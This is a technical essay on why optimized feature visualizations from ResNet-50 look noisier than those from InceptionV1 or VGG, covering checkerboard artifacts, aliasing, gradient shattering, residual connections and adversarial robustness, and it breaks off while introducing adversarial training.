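### How the patterns build up

Patterns from several layers combine. Suppose two consecutive convolutions each have a kernel size of 3, a stride of 2 and all weights equal to 1. In the backward pass, the later convolution turns a uniform gradient into a repeating 1, 2 pattern, and the earlier one turns that into a repeating 3, 2, 3, 1 pattern. The largest gradient is then three times the smallest in one dimension, and nine times in two. The combined pattern also has a coarser component, because it repeats every four inputs instead of every two.

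Convolutions with a stride of 1 tend to weaken checkerboard patterns. A kernel with three equal weights turns 1, 2, 1, 2 into 5, 4, 5, 4, which cuts the ratio between neighboring values from 2 to 1.25, and a kernel with two equal weights removes the pattern. Learned kernels are rarely so simple, and Odena, Dumoulin and Olah found that stride-1 layers dampen the artifacts quite well but do not remove them completely.

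A strided convolution should therefore do the most harm as the first layer, where no other layer stands between it and the pixels. Odena, Dumoulin and Olah found a result consistent with this when they trained image generators against a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell generated images from real ones and provides the gradient used to train the generator. The generated images had strong artifacts that repeated every two pixels when the discriminator's first layer had a stride of 2, but only very mild artifacts when that layer was an ordinary convolution. This is the closest thing to a controlled test of how a strided layer affects images, although the optimizer was adjusting a generator's weights instead of a single image.

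The optimizer adds the gradient to the same image thousands of times. If the image isn't shifted between steps, the grid falls on the same pixels each time. Under plain gradient ascent, a pixel with four times the gradient changes four times as much. Adam, which the 2017 recipe uses, would largely even out a steady difference like this if it worked directly on pixels. But it cannot change a pixel whose gradient is always zero, and it would not remove a grid of opposite signs like the one in *Smooth Deep Saliency*. Max pooling may also reinforce its own pattern, because the largest input in each pooling window receives the gradient, which raises it further and makes it more likely to be the largest again at the next step.

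Moving the image between steps reduces the checkerboard pattern, because each pixel then gets strong gradients at some steps and weak ones at others. Odena, Dumoulin and Olah ran DeepDream with the image in a fixed position and got severe artifacts. They got fewer when they moved the image at each step.

The random shifts and the Fourier parameterization in the 2017 recipe should therefore remove most of a fine checkerboard pattern. If checkerboard patterns were the main reason for the gap between architectures, turning on the shifts should shrink that gap a lot. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of the gap with and without the shifts.

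### Whether the patterns are stronger in ResNet-50

InceptionV1 also has a strided convolution and overlapping pooling, so checkerboard patterns can explain why it gives cleaner images than ResNet-50 only if the patterns are weaker in InceptionV1.

Both networks, like VGG, halve the grid five times. Each halving leaves a pattern that repeats every two cells of the layer's input. Each cell corresponds to more pixels in deeper layers, so the five halvings leave patterns at five scales.

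| Pattern repeats every | VGG-16 | InceptionV1 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 pixels | 2×2 max pool | 7×7 convolution | 7×7 convolution |
| 4 pixels | 2×2 max pool | 3×3 max pool | 3×3 max pool |
| 8, 16 and 32 pixels | 2×2 max pools | 3×3 max pools | 3×3 or 1×1 convolutions |

InceptionV1 and ResNet-50 have the same kinds of layers at the two finest scales and differ only at the three coarser ones. The overlap calculation therefore gives no reason to expect more of the finest grid from ResNet-50, yet people mostly complain about pixel-scale noise. A coarse grid can still add some fine detail, because the earlier layers spread each cell's gradient over the pixels through their own filters, and an isolated strong cell leaves an isolated patch of that filter's pattern. But if the strided convolutions in ResNet-50's later stages were responsible for the noise, a comparison of the two networks'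 gradients should show extra energy in ResNet-50's at periods of 8, 16 and 32 pixels.

The checkerboard patterns in ResNet-50 may depend on which version of the network someone uses. In the first block of each of the last three stages, both branches shrink the grid. The main branch has three convolutions, and the shortcut has a 1×1 convolution with a stride of 2 in place of the plain residual connection. If the main branch's stride is also in a 1×1 convolution, both branches use the same quarter of the cells, and the rest get no gradient in any channel. This is the strongest case for a difference from InceptionV1, because the cells that get no gradient through InceptionV1's max pools vary between channels.

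If the stride is in the 3×3 convolution instead, then with the usual padding, the shortcut uses the cells that this convolution covers only once. If all the weights were equal, the shortcut would reduce the ratio of coverage between the most and least covered cells from 4 to 2. These versions should therefore have a much weaker grid, and comparing optimized images from the two versions would be an easy way to test the whole explanation.

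*Model Stitching and Visualization How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time* (2023) gives some evidence that the 1×1 convolutions matter. It studies inversion, or reconstructing an image from a network's activations, and one of its methods is gradient descent on the pixels. It attributes noise in its reconstructions from a ResNet-50 and a ResNet-34 to the 1×1 convolutions with a stride of 2 in both networks. For ResNet-34, this can only be part of the explanation, because the 1×1 convolution is in the shortcut and a 3×3 convolution in the main branch reaches the cells it skips.

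The same study scored a reconstruction by passing it and the original picture through a second network and comparing the outputs. Scores were relatively high when both networks had strided convolutions, and lower when the second one did not. This is probably because networks with strided convolutions are insensitive to some of the same noise, so a score from one can miss noise in a reconstruction from another. Automatic rankings of architectures based on such scores could therefore be misleading.

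The overlap calculation explains VGG better. VGG's first convolutions all have a stride of 1, so they smooth the gradient between the first pooling layer and the pixels. In InceptionV1 and ResNet-50, the gradient reaches the pixels directly from a strided convolution. This explanation is consistent with the discriminator experiment and with Olah's second-hand remark that VGG doesn't need an image prior. It also implies that InceptionV1 and ResNet-50 should differ less from each other than either does from VGG.

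Vision transformers divide an image into patches that don't overlap, so every pixel is covered equally, yet Zimmermann and colleagues got no coherent images from them with the standard method. Equal coverage can still produce a grid, because a pixel's gradient depends on the weights for its position in the patch, and those weights repeat every 16 pixels. No later patches overlap to smooth the seams. But nobody has shown that this grid ruins the images, and transformers also differ from convolutional networks in many other ways.

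### Blurring before downsampling

Removing the suspected cause and checking whether the images improve is a better test than comparing finished networks. The standard remedy, from signal processing, is to blur a signal before keeping only every second value. Without the blur, fine patterns turn into false coarse ones, an effect called aliasing. Because the backward pass is the transpose of the forward pass, the blur also smooths the gradient.

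*Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) showed how to add the blur to existing designs. Max pooling is equivalent to taking the maximum at every position and then discarding most of the results, and the blur goes between these two steps. A strided convolution becomes a convolution with a stride of 1, followed by the blur and then subsampling.

Zhang wanted networks whose predictions don't change when an image shifts slightly. Max pooling in windows of two turns the signal 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 into 0, 1, 0, 1, but shifting the signal by one place changes the result to 1, 1, 1, 1. With a blur between taking the maximum and downsampling, the two results are 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, which are much closer.

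Zhang's blur filters also happen to keep a uniform gradient uniform as it passes back through the subsampling, because in each filter the weights at odd and even positions have equal sums. The weakest filter has two equal weights, which is the same as average pooling. The middle one has weights in the proportions 1, 2, 1, and $1 + 1 = 2$. The strongest has 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, where $1 + 6 + 1$ and $4 + 4$ are both 8.

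The change raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet by 0.7 to 0.9 percentage points and made its predictions up to 2.1 points more consistent when the image shifted. Zhang left the stride in ResNet's first convolution unchanged because running it at full resolution would take too much computation, so the grid with a period of two pixels remains. He did not test how the change affects feature visualization.

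In *Geodesics of learned representations*, Hénaff and Simoncelli (2015) took a picture and a copy that was shifted by 8 pixels, rotated by 4 degrees or enlarged by 10%. They then optimized a sequence of images between the two so that VGG-16's activations followed the shortest possible path. If a network handles movement well, the sequence should show the picture moving smoothly. VGG-16's sequence instead looked like a double exposure, with obvious aliasing artifacts.

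VGG's convolutions don't skip any positions, so Hénaff and Simoncelli suspected that max pooling caused the artifacts. They replaced it with L2 pooling, which squares the activations, blurs them over a 6×6 window and takes the square root. Most of the artifacts disappeared, and the sequences came close to the true movements. L2 pooling passes gradient to every active input in the window, in proportion to the input's activation and its weight in the blur, rather than only to the largest input.

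This is fairly clean evidence, because the convolutional weights apparently stayed the same and only the pooling changed. But L2 pooling changes both the gradient and which images count as lying on the shortest path, and either change could have removed the artifacts. The experiment also shows that pooling causes problems even in VGG, the network people find easiest to work with.

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) provide the best evidence from human participants in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. A model metamer is an image that produces nearly the same activations as a given photograph at a chosen stage of a network. Feather, Durango and colleagues (2019) had already made such images by gradient descent from noise in *Metamers of neural networks reveal divergence from human perceptual systems*. The later study ran 24,000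 steps per image and deliberately used no image prior in its main experiments, so noise that barely changes the activations at the chosen stage can remain in the image. Participants saw a metamer for 300 milliseconds and chose one of 16 categories, such as bear, clock or truck.

One experiment compared three versions of AlexNet, with 20 participants:

- The standard network.
- LowpassAlexNet, with blurring before its downsampling steps to reduce aliasing.
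- VOneAlexNet, which begins with fixed filters and added noise modeled on the primary visual cortex.

Reducing aliasing made metamers from the intermediate stages much easier for people to recognize, but made little difference at the final stages. Other networks were also better at classifying LowpassAlexNet's metamers from intermediate stages.

VOneAlexNet and LowpassAlexNet were about equally resistant to adversarial perturbations, and both were more resistant than the standard network. But people recognized LowpassAlexNet's metamers far more often than VOneAlexNet's, so adversarial robustness alone can't explain the difference.

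This test of the remedy is the closest to feature visualization, and it supports the view that coarse sampling makes optimized images worse. The failure at the final stages matters just as much, because many people try to visualize class outputs and late units. Feather and colleagues tested ten standard vision networks of various designs, and people were near chance at recognizing metamers from the last stages of every one, so something other than aliasing must be responsible there. Metamers also match activations from a real photograph, so the caution about style transfer applies here too. AlexNet has no residual connections either, so the experiment can't show how much a ResNet would gain.

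### CLIP's ResNets

The ResNets in OpenAI's CLIP look like a natural experiment because they downsample differently from an ordinary ResNet. They average neighboring cells before each of the last three reductions in resolution, in both branches, and use average pooling instead of max pooling. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) contains readable visualizations of units in these networks, one of which responds to Spider-Man in photographs, drawings and written text. These images show that feature visualization can work on a residual network.

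The CLIP visualizations are weak evidence that the averaging helped. CLIP's training data and objective were also different, so its units may detect things that are easier to draw. Its ResNets also differ from ordinary ResNets in their first and last layers. For some of the pictures, Goh and colleagues added a term that steers the optimizer toward a theme such as faces or logos, which is a strong image prior.

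By the overlap count, however, the first layer should produce a stronger fine grid in CLIP's ResNets than in ordinary ones. CLIP's ResNets start with a 3×3 convolution with a stride of 2, where an ordinary ResNet has a 7×7 one, so the number of filter windows that include each pixel varies by a factor of 4 instead of 1.8. If CLIP's images are readable anyway, either the usual shifts and rescaling are enough to deal with that grid, or the grid was never the main problem.

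In the nine-network comparison by Zimmermann and colleagues, optimized images from the CLIP ResNet-50 scored significantly lower than those from the robust ResNet-50, which keeps the ordinary strided convolutions. The comparison has the same confounds, since the two networks learned from different data, but the result makes it hard to argue that blurred downsampling is either necessary for good images or the biggest influence on them.

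A fair test would compare an ordinary ResNet-50 with one that was also trained on ImageNet labels and differs only in its downsampling. Zhang has published networks of this kind, which blur feature maps before subsampling them, so the test would require no new training. It would run the same optimization on both networks, at the same layers, with and without an image prior.

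## Depth and residual connections

Explanations of why ResNets give noisier images often merge two claims: that gradients become noisier as networks get deeper, and that residual connections spoil optimized images. ResNet-50 is deep and has residual connections, so its images alone can't be used to tell the two effects apart. The main theoretical result on depth suggests that residual connections make gradients more stable, which puts the two claims in conflict.

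### How depth affects gradients

*The Shattered Gradients Problem* (Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues, 2017) examines how much a network's gradient changes when its input changes. The simplest network in the paper maps one number to another through hidden layers, each with 200 rectifiers, or ReLUs, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. The researchers gave this network random weights and computed the derivative of its output at 256 evenly spaced inputs. With one hidden layer, the derivative changed gradually, so neighboring inputs had similar derivatives. With 24 layers, it resembled white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the next. Balduzzi and colleagues call this loss of similarity shattering. The derivatives of a 50-layer residual network were less erratic than those of the 24-layer network but more erratic than those of the network with one hidden layer.

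To measure shattering, let $g_i$ be the derivative of the network's summed outputs with respect to some neuron when the input is $x^{(i)}$. The correlation between the gradients at two inputs is

$$\rho_{ij} = \frac{\langle g_i \, g_j \rangle}{\sqrt{\langle g_i^2 \rangle \, \langle g_j^2 \rangle}}$$

where the angle brackets stand for an average over random weights. At a correlation of 1, the gradient at one input predicts the gradient at the other exactly. At 0, it gives no information about it.

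The rate of decay can be derived by counting paths. A gradient is a sum over all the paths from the neuron to the output. A path contributes the product of its weights if every neuron on it is active, and nothing otherwise. Since the weights are random and independent, the products for different paths are uncorrelated, so only paths that are active for both inputs add to the numerator of the correlation. Under the assumption that each input activates half the neurons in every layer and that a quarter are active for both, each layer halves the fraction of active paths that the two inputs share. The correlation after $L$ layers is therefore $1/2^L$.

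A residual connection adds a route around each layer that is open for every input. Without batch normalization, each block multiplies the correlation's numerator by $1 + \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{3}{2}$ and its denominator by $1 + 1 = 2$, so the correlation falls to $\tfrac{3}{4}$ of its previous value. Batch normalization slows this decay much further. The signal grows from block to block, and the normalization scales it back down before each layer, so each new block contributes less relative to what the residual connection carries. Some networks also multiply each block's output by a small number $\beta$, which slows the decay again.

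| Network | Correlation at depth $L$ | At $L = 100$ |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | $1/2^L$ | Practically 0 |
| Residual, without batch normalization | $(3/4)^L$ | Practically 0 |
| Residual, with batch normalization, $\beta = 1$ | About $1/\sqrt{L}$ | 0.1 |
| Residual, with batch normalization, $\beta = 0.1$ | About $1/(\beta\sqrt{L})$ | 0.7 |

(The approximate formula would give 1 in the last row. The 0.7 is the value that Balduzzi and colleagues give for the full model.)

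A residual network should therefore have less noisy gradients than a plain network of equal depth. Balduzzi and colleagues tested this with convolutional networks of 2 to 50 layers on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. In the plain networks, similarities between the gradients for different photographs quickly disappeared as depth increased, but they were still visible at 50 layers in the residual networks, which used $\beta = 0.1$.

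InceptionV1 produces better images than ResNet-50, but if the formulas applied directly to these networks and shattering determined image quality, ResNet-50 should do far better. ResNet-50 has 16 residual blocks and no small $\beta$, which gives a correlation of about $1/\sqrt{16}$, or 0.25. A plain network with the 22 layers of InceptionV1 would have a correlation of about one in four million.

A good reason not to apply the formulas this way is that they describe networks at initialization, while feature visualization is only of interest on trained networks. Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease during training, but they don't calculate by how much.

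The assumption about active neurons also fits ResNet-50 better than InceptionV1, because it holds on average in networks with batch normalization. Without batch normalization, the share of neurons that two inputs both activate rises with depth. In the 50th layer of one such plain network, most neurons were either always on or always off, so the layer was almost linear and contributed little to gradient shattering. VGG and the original InceptionV1 have no batch normalization, so their gradients at initialization are probably smoother than $1/2^L$ implies. Batch normalization itself may therefore make gradients less smooth, at least in plain networks.

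The most basic problem is that people use "noisy gradient" for two different things. Shattering means that the gradient changes unpredictably from one image to the next, whereas the noise in a feature visualization is a pattern across the pixels of one image. A linear network can have the second kind of noise without the first. Its gradient is the same for every input, so gradients at different inputs have a correlation of 1 and there is no shattering. But if its weights alternate in sign from pixel to pixel, the gradient is high-frequency noise.

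Shattering could still harm feature visualization indirectly, because gradient ascent relies on nearby images having similar gradients. Over the 2,560 steps of the 2017 recipe, gradients that all agreed would move the image 2,560 times as far as one step, while unrelated gradients would typically move it only about $\sqrt{2560}$, or 51, times as far, in a direction that depended mostly on chance. Transformation robustness similarly relies on an image and its shifted copies having similar gradients. The idea that depth makes feature visualization harder also appears in work on MACO, a later visualization method, but the theory of shattering gives no reason to expect it to affect ResNets more than plain networks.

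A comparison within the ResNet family could test depth more directly. ResNet18 has fewer layers than InceptionV1, and the family also includes versions with 34, 50, 101 and 152 layers. If depth were the cause, images from ResNet18 should be about as clean as those from InceptionV1, and images from the deeper ResNets should get steadily worse. The usable ResNet18 images in *Interpreting the Residual Stream of ResNet18* fit this prediction, but the study doesn't compare them with images from other networks.

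### Removing residual connections in style transfer

The strongest evidence against residual connections comes from style transfer. In *Rethinking and Improving the Robustness of Image Style Transfer*, Wang, Li and Vasconcelos (2021) investigated why VGG-19 transfers style so much better than ResNet-50. With trained weights, ResNet-50 transferred mainly simple color patterns and produced much noisier images than VGG-19. The gap was even wider with random weights, where VGG-19 did about as well as when trained but ResNet-50 failed to transfer the style at all. Wang et al. concluded that the difference comes more from the architecture than from what the networks learn.

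They then varied the parts of the architecture, including kernel sizes, depth, batch normalization, the number of channels, and whether the network downsamples with strides or max pooling. Residual connections mattered most. The main sequence of networks, all with random weights, ran as follows:

| Network | Residual connections | Other changes to ResNet-50 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Yes | None | Style barely transfers |
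| NoResNet | No | None | Much better, closer to VGG-19 than to ResNet-50 |
| Pseudo-VGG | No | First 7×7 convolution becomes 3×3, simpler two-convolution blocks, max pooling between stages | Closer still to VGG-19 |
| Pseudo-ResVGG | Yes | Same as pseudo-VGG | The worst of all |

The last row makes this a good experiment because it tests whether the other changes caused the improvement. If they had caused most of it, pseudo-ResVGG should have kept some, but putting the residual connections back removed all of it. The blocks in NoResNet and pseudo-VGG still contain batch normalization, so batch normalization can't be the main problem for style transfer. The experiment's main weakness is that the results in the table are judgments of example pictures.

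To explain the result, Wang and colleagues measured the activations in each stage of these networks on ten style images. The largest activation grew with depth in both networks with residual connections, while activations tended to shrink in both networks without them. They also used a softmax to turn each layer's activations into a probability distribution and calculated its entropy, which is high when the values are spread evenly and near zero when one value dominates. Entropy fell with depth in the networks with residual connections, almost to zero in pseudo-ResVGG, and stayed high in the others. The Gram matrices showed the same pattern.

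A few very large values harm style transfer because the style loss adds up squared differences. An optimizer can reduce this loss fastest by matching the largest entries, so it reproduces a few dominant patterns at the expense of the rest. Wang and colleagues also explain the problem by analogy with knowledge distillation, in which one network is trained on another's outputs. Evenly spread targets make this training easier because the gradients vary less.

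### Why the peaks grow

In a standard ResNet, the addition comes just before a ReLU, so the output of block $l$ is

$$F^l = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(R(F^{l-1}) + F^{l-1}\big)$$

where $R$ is the residual, the part that the block's own layers compute. $F^{l-1}$ came out of the previous block's ReLU, so it is never negative. An activation that is already large stays large unless the block produces a large negative residual for it. Wang and colleagues argue that a network may be unable to do this in one channel without producing large positive residuals in others. They call the result a game of "whack-a-mole," in which pushing down one peak raises another. When they followed activations at randomly chosen positions through the network, they saw this happen, though they published only ten such tracks, from one style image.

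Peaks can grow even without this trade-off. Suppose each block adds a random number with mean zero, and the ReLU then sets any negative total to zero. The activation follows a random walk that can't go below zero, and its typical size grows roughly with the square root of the number of blocks. This accumulation doesn't happen in a plain network, because each block replaces the old value instead of adding to it.

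The argument doesn't apply to the first block of each of ResNet-50's four stages, where the shortcut contains a convolution and batch normalization, so the value it adds can be negative. A peak can easily disappear in these blocks. The longest run of plain additions is five blocks.

Wang and colleagues tried starting the residual connection before the previous block's ReLU, so that both numbers in the addition could be negative. This lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 76% to 62% on ImageNet and from 77% to 65% on CIFAR-100. They rejected the change because of the lower accuracy and didn't show whether it improves style transfer, so the experiment doesn't test their explanation of the peaks.

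### Smoothing the activations

Their preferred remedy leaves the network alone and changes the loss. Before computing the content and style losses, the program applies a softmax to all the activations in a layer:

$$\sigma\big(F^l_{ik}\big) = \frac{e^{F^l_{ik}}}{\sum_{m,n} e^{F^l_{mn}}}$$

where $i$ and $m$ are channels and $k$ and $n$ are positions. The aim is a more even set of values, so that no single peak controls the loss. Wang and colleagues tested this with crowd workers, who saw two results and picked the one that looked more like the style image. The table gives the share who preferred the smoothed version.

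| Network | Trained weights | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 83.0% | 84.3% |
| Wide ResNet | 67.7% | 94.6% |
| Inception-v3 | 65.3% | 89.3% |
| VGG-19 | 51.7% | 55.7% |

Smoothing made little difference to VGG-19, whose activations were already fairly even. In a direct comparison of trained networks, workers chose ResNet-50 with smoothing over VGG-19 without it 66.7% of the time. They judged only how closely the results resembled the style image, so a method could do well even if it damaged the content.

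The remedy works, but its success doesn't prove that uneven activations were the problem. Wang and colleagues report that multiplying the activations by a constant below 0.1 also worked. Multiplying by a constant doesn't change the ratios between activations. It does change the balance between the two losses, because the content loss depends on the square of the activations and the style loss on the fourth power. Some of the improvement could therefore come from making the activations smaller overall or from changing this balance.

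### Whether the result carries over to feature visualization

The ablation used random weights, which is reasonable for style transfer because it works on VGG-19 with random weights. A unit in a random network has learned nothing, so there is no meaningful feature for an optimized image to show. To test whether residual connections affect feature visualization, someone would have to train a ResNet and the same network without residual connections, then optimize images for both. Kobayashi and Shouno had such a pair but published no optimized images for the plain network.

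Very deep plain networks are hard to train, which could make the comparison unfair at greater depths. Balduzzi and colleagues describe a possible solution, which is to prevent shattering by choosing starting weights that make a network behave like a linear one at first. On CIFAR-10, this let them train plain networks almost 200 layers deep to about the same accuracy as ResNets. Nobody seems to have used these networks for feature visualization.

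The objectives also have different gradients, so the peaks that dominate a style loss have no obvious way to dominate the objective for a single unit. For two different channels $i$ and $j$, the derivative of the Gram matrix entry $G_{ij}$ with respect to the activation $F_i(p)$ is $F_j(p)$. A peak in channel $j$ therefore enlarges the gradient for every channel paired with it. Feature visualization maximizes the chosen activation, so the derivative at the target is 1 however large the other channels are. Further back, the gradient passes through fixed weights and through ReLUs that are either on or off, so it doesn't depend on how far an activation is above zero.

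A small test in the same study supports the same conclusion. Wang and colleagues reconstructed photographs from one layer of a trained ResNet-50, starting from random noise, a task that uses no Gram matrices. Smoothing raised the average score from 27.9 to 28.3 decibels, which corresponds to a squared error about 9% lower. This improvement is modest compared with the change in style transfer.

Inception networks make the argument from style transfer even harder to apply. Wang and colleagues list them among the networks that do badly at style transfer, citing the InceptionV1 paper among others. They tested a later version, Inception-v3, and describe it as relying on shortcut connections. But Inception modules concatenate the outputs of their branches and don't add them to the input. So a network without residual connections can also do badly at style transfer, and smoothing can help it. If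 InceptionV1, the network best known for clean feature visualizations, also does badly, then success at one task would be an unreliable guide to success at the other.

Cadena and colleagues instead attribute VGG-19's advantage at style transfer to a shortage of texture detectors in ResNet-50. They also found that units in a VGG-19 with random weights tolerate far less variation in the image than trained ones do. That makes it hard for their explanation to account for the good style transfer Wang and colleagues got from random weights. Each account may explain part of the gap. For feature visualization, the difference in what trained units detect seems more relevant than activation peaks in untrained networks.

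Residual connections don't always ruin optimized images. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* contains images from ResNet50V2, a modified ResNet, made by optimizing Fourier coefficients for 1,000 steps with random transformations. The researchers found them more coherent than those from MobileNet, a small convolutional network. Images for the ladybug class, for example, show red and black spotted patterns. The researchers credit the residual connections, but they didn't test this by removing them, and they judged the coherence themselves.

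ResNet50V2 has no ReLU after the addition, so the values passed between blocks can be negative. This weakens the argument about growing peaks for V2, even though it keeps its residual connections. Comparing V2 with the original ResNet-50 could help show whether the position of the ReLU matters for feature visualization, but it would not fully isolate that effect because the two versions also place batch normalization differently.

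### Choosing a target inside or after a block

Residual connections could also affect the images by changing what a channel means. If the ReLUs are ignored, a channel at the end of a stage with $n$ blocks contains

$$x + R_1 + R_2 + \dots + R_n$$

where $x$ is what entered the stage and each $R$ is one block's contribution. ResNet-50's longest stage has six blocks. An optimizer can raise the total through any of the terms, so the image might mix several patterns or show whichever one is easiest to increase. A channel at the end of a block's own layers, just before the addition, contains only that block's contribution. This hypothesis predicts that optimized images for targets inside a block are easier to understand than those for targets after the addition.

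Early studies of ResNets found that a channel tends to keep its meaning from block to block. In *Visualizing Residual Networks*, Chu, Yang and Tadinada (2017) looked at dataset examples for channels after each block of ResNet-50. They also used guided backpropagation, which highlights the parts of a photograph that drive a unit, but they did not optimize any images. For channel 1660 in the last stage, the number of top nine photographs showing a tandem bicycle rose from one after the first block to six after the second and nine after the third. They found few matching units in two neighboring layers of AlexNet, which has no residual connections.

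Chu and colleagues also examined this channel inside the second and third blocks, before the addition. It responded to bicycles with two seats in the second block and to spokes in the third, which together make a sensible tandem detector. So a channel can combine different contributions and still be easy to interpret. But Chu and colleagues picked this example because it was interesting, and they left a wider study of the layers inside blocks to future work.

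In their 34-layer ResNet, Kobayashi and Shouno also found that the same channel responded to similar things in different layers. After the first max pooling layer, 13 channels of the ResNet were zero for every validation image, compared with 2 in the network without residual connections. Adding random noise to the 13 empty channels raised the ResNet's loss by 1.27, while the same test barely changed the plain network's loss. Kobayashi and Shouno suspect that the ResNet reserves some channels for later blocks to add features unlike those of the first layer. Noise in these channels would then travel along the residual connections and interfere with those features.

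*Interpreting the Residual Stream of ResNet18* measures the mixing with optimized images. For each channel, the study compares an image optimized for the block's input with one optimized for the block's own contribution, and records how strongly each activates the channel after the addition. The ratio of the first activation to the second is the mix ratio:

- Near 1, both images activate the output about equally, so the channel mixes the two.
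- Well below 1, the block's contribution has overwritten the input.
- Well above 1, the input has passed through almost unchanged.

Downsampling blocks mostly overwrote their input. Most other blocks had a wider range of ratios, but in the network's last block, every channel fell in the lowest group. This counts against mixing as the main cause of bad images, because late units are usually the hardest to visualize, yet the last block of ResNet18 mixes the least. ResNet-50 has longer stages and might mix more, but the study doesn't cover it.

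Even where channels do mix, the parts can belong together. Longon (2025), in *Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18*, looked for channels whose input prefers a small version of a pattern while the block adds a response to a larger version. After the addition, such a channel responds to both sizes. The test required two things:

1. Enlarging the image optimized for the input makes it activate the block's own contribution more.
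2. The images optimized for the input and for the contribution activate the output to a similar degree, with neither activation more than 1.5 times the other.

About 18% of the channels passed in each of two middle blocks, compared with 9.4% and 1.5% in two earlier blocks and none in the rest. The examples include cylinders, spots and a complex curve.

For these channels, the top photographs at the input did not overlap with those before the addition, while the top photographs after the addition often included some of each. A single optimized image, even a clean one, would therefore show only part of what the channel detects. But Longon defined the groups using optimized images, and notes that the results can vary from run to run. When he disabled these channels, the network's accuracy fell disproportionately on enlarged photographs, but the effect was small.

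The two ResNet18 studies show images from before and after the addition side by side, but they don't compare how noisy or recognizable the images are. They also used different random shifts for different targets. In block 2.1, for example, the program shifted images by up to 4 pixels for targets before the addition and up to 16 for targets after it. Weaker shifts remove less high-frequency noise, so a comparison by eye would be biased against the targets before the addition in that block.

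The target's position relative to the ReLU after the addition also matters. If the target is the block's final output, after the ReLU, and the chosen unit is off for the starting image, the ReLU blocks the gradient. A researcher could then get a failed image and wrongly blame the residual connection. *Interpreting the Residual Stream of ResNet18* avoids this by targeting the value after the addition but before the ReLU.

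Vision transformers also have residual connections. In *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022), standard feature visualization gave uninterpretable, adversarial-looking images for the keys, queries and values, the vectors that a transformer uses to exchange information between patches. The method worked on the features in the feed-forward layers, which process each patch separately. So the choice of target can decide whether feature visualization works on a given network. However, all of these targets are inside blocks, and the paper links the difference to the much larger number of features in the feed-forward layers, not to whether the target comes before or after an addition.

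When the target is inside a residual block, the block's input contains the sum of the earlier contributions, and the gradient still has to pass back through all the earlier blocks to reach the pixels. A better target could make an image easier to understand, but it would not remove noise that arises along the way.

### Good images from networks with residual connections

Robust ResNets are the clearest test of whether depth and residual connections make good optimized images impossible, because they differ from ordinary ResNets only in their training. In the nine-network comparison by Zimmermann and colleagues, people did substantially better with optimized images from robust ResNets than with those from ordinary ones. *Backward Feature Correction* (2020), a theoretical study of how layers learn together, also uses an adversarially trained wide ResNet to picture what individual neurons detect.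 Residual connections and 50 layers are therefore not enough to make optimized images fail. They could still contribute to the noise in ordinary ResNets, but only in combination with the weights that ordinary training produces.

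## Adversarial robustness

Because robust ResNets give so much better optimized images than ordinary ones, some researchers suspect that adversarial robustness also explains the difference between architectures. The argument has four steps:

1. Networks trained in the ordinary way rely partly on non-robust features, patterns that predict the label but that a tiny perturbation can reverse.
2. Gradient ascent without an image prior exploits these patterns, because they raise an activation a lot for a small change in the pixels. To people they look like noise.
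3. Some architectures rely on non-robust features more than others do.
4. Those architectures therefore give noisier images.

The claims about what networks learn and what gradient ascent exploits have good experimental support. There is much less evidence that ResNets rely on non-robust features more than InceptionV1 does.

### Non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry the image is. With two classes labeled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, and $f$ shifted to average zero, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

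$$\mathbb{E}\big[\, y\, f(x) \,\big] > 0$$

The feature is robust if the correlation survives when an adversary adds the worst allowed perturbation $\delta$ to every image:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[ \min_{\delta \in \Delta}\, y\, f(x+\delta) \Big] > 0$$

Here $\Delta$ is the set of allowed perturbations, usually ones too small for people to notice. A non-robust feature is useful but not robust. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so it doesn't favor a visible ear over an invisible pattern that predicts the label equally well.

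To find out whether such patterns exist in real photographs, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks completely mislabeled:

1. Take a photograph, say of a dog, and pick another class at random, say "cat."
2. Perturb the photograph slightly until a standard network classifies it as a cat. To a person it still looks like a dog.
3. Label it "cat," and do the same for the rest of the training set.
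4. Train a new network on the result and test it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

If the perturbations were meaningless, the new network should do no better than guessing. On CIFAR-10, where guessing gets about 10%, it reached 63.3% accuracy. On Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of the ImageNet classes into nine broad ones, it reached 87.9%. Networks trained on the original photographs got 95.3% and 96.6%.

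A little of this accuracy may come from visible features, because the perturbations can change those slightly too. A stricter version of the experiment addresses this by giving all photographs of one class the same wrong label, so a network that relies on visible features will learn the wrong answers. Networks trained this way still reached 43.7% and 64.4% accuracy.

Some researchers dispute this interpretation. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful these features are, arguing that a network should be able to learn good general representations from useful features alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes perturbations that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs," which exploit blind spots in a particular network's weights. Ilyas and colleagues had already allowed for such cases.

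Noise in feature visualization could come from either a useful feature or a blind spot in the network, since all it requires is a unit that responds strongly to some fine pattern. If the noise reflects a useful feature, an image prior that removes it hides part of what the unit detects, which is the complaint Ilyas and colleagues make about image priors. If the noise only exploits a blind spot, removing it loses little. One way to tell the two apart would be to check whether a noisy image made on one network also activates similar units in a separately trained network, as a useful pattern often should but a blind spot should not.

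### Adversarial training

The usual way to make a network robust is adversarial training. Ordinary training looks for the weights $\theta$ that minimize the average loss $\mathcal{L}$ on the training images. Adversarial training minimizes the loss that remains after an adversary has made it as large as possible:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}_\theta(x+\delta,\, y) \Big]$$

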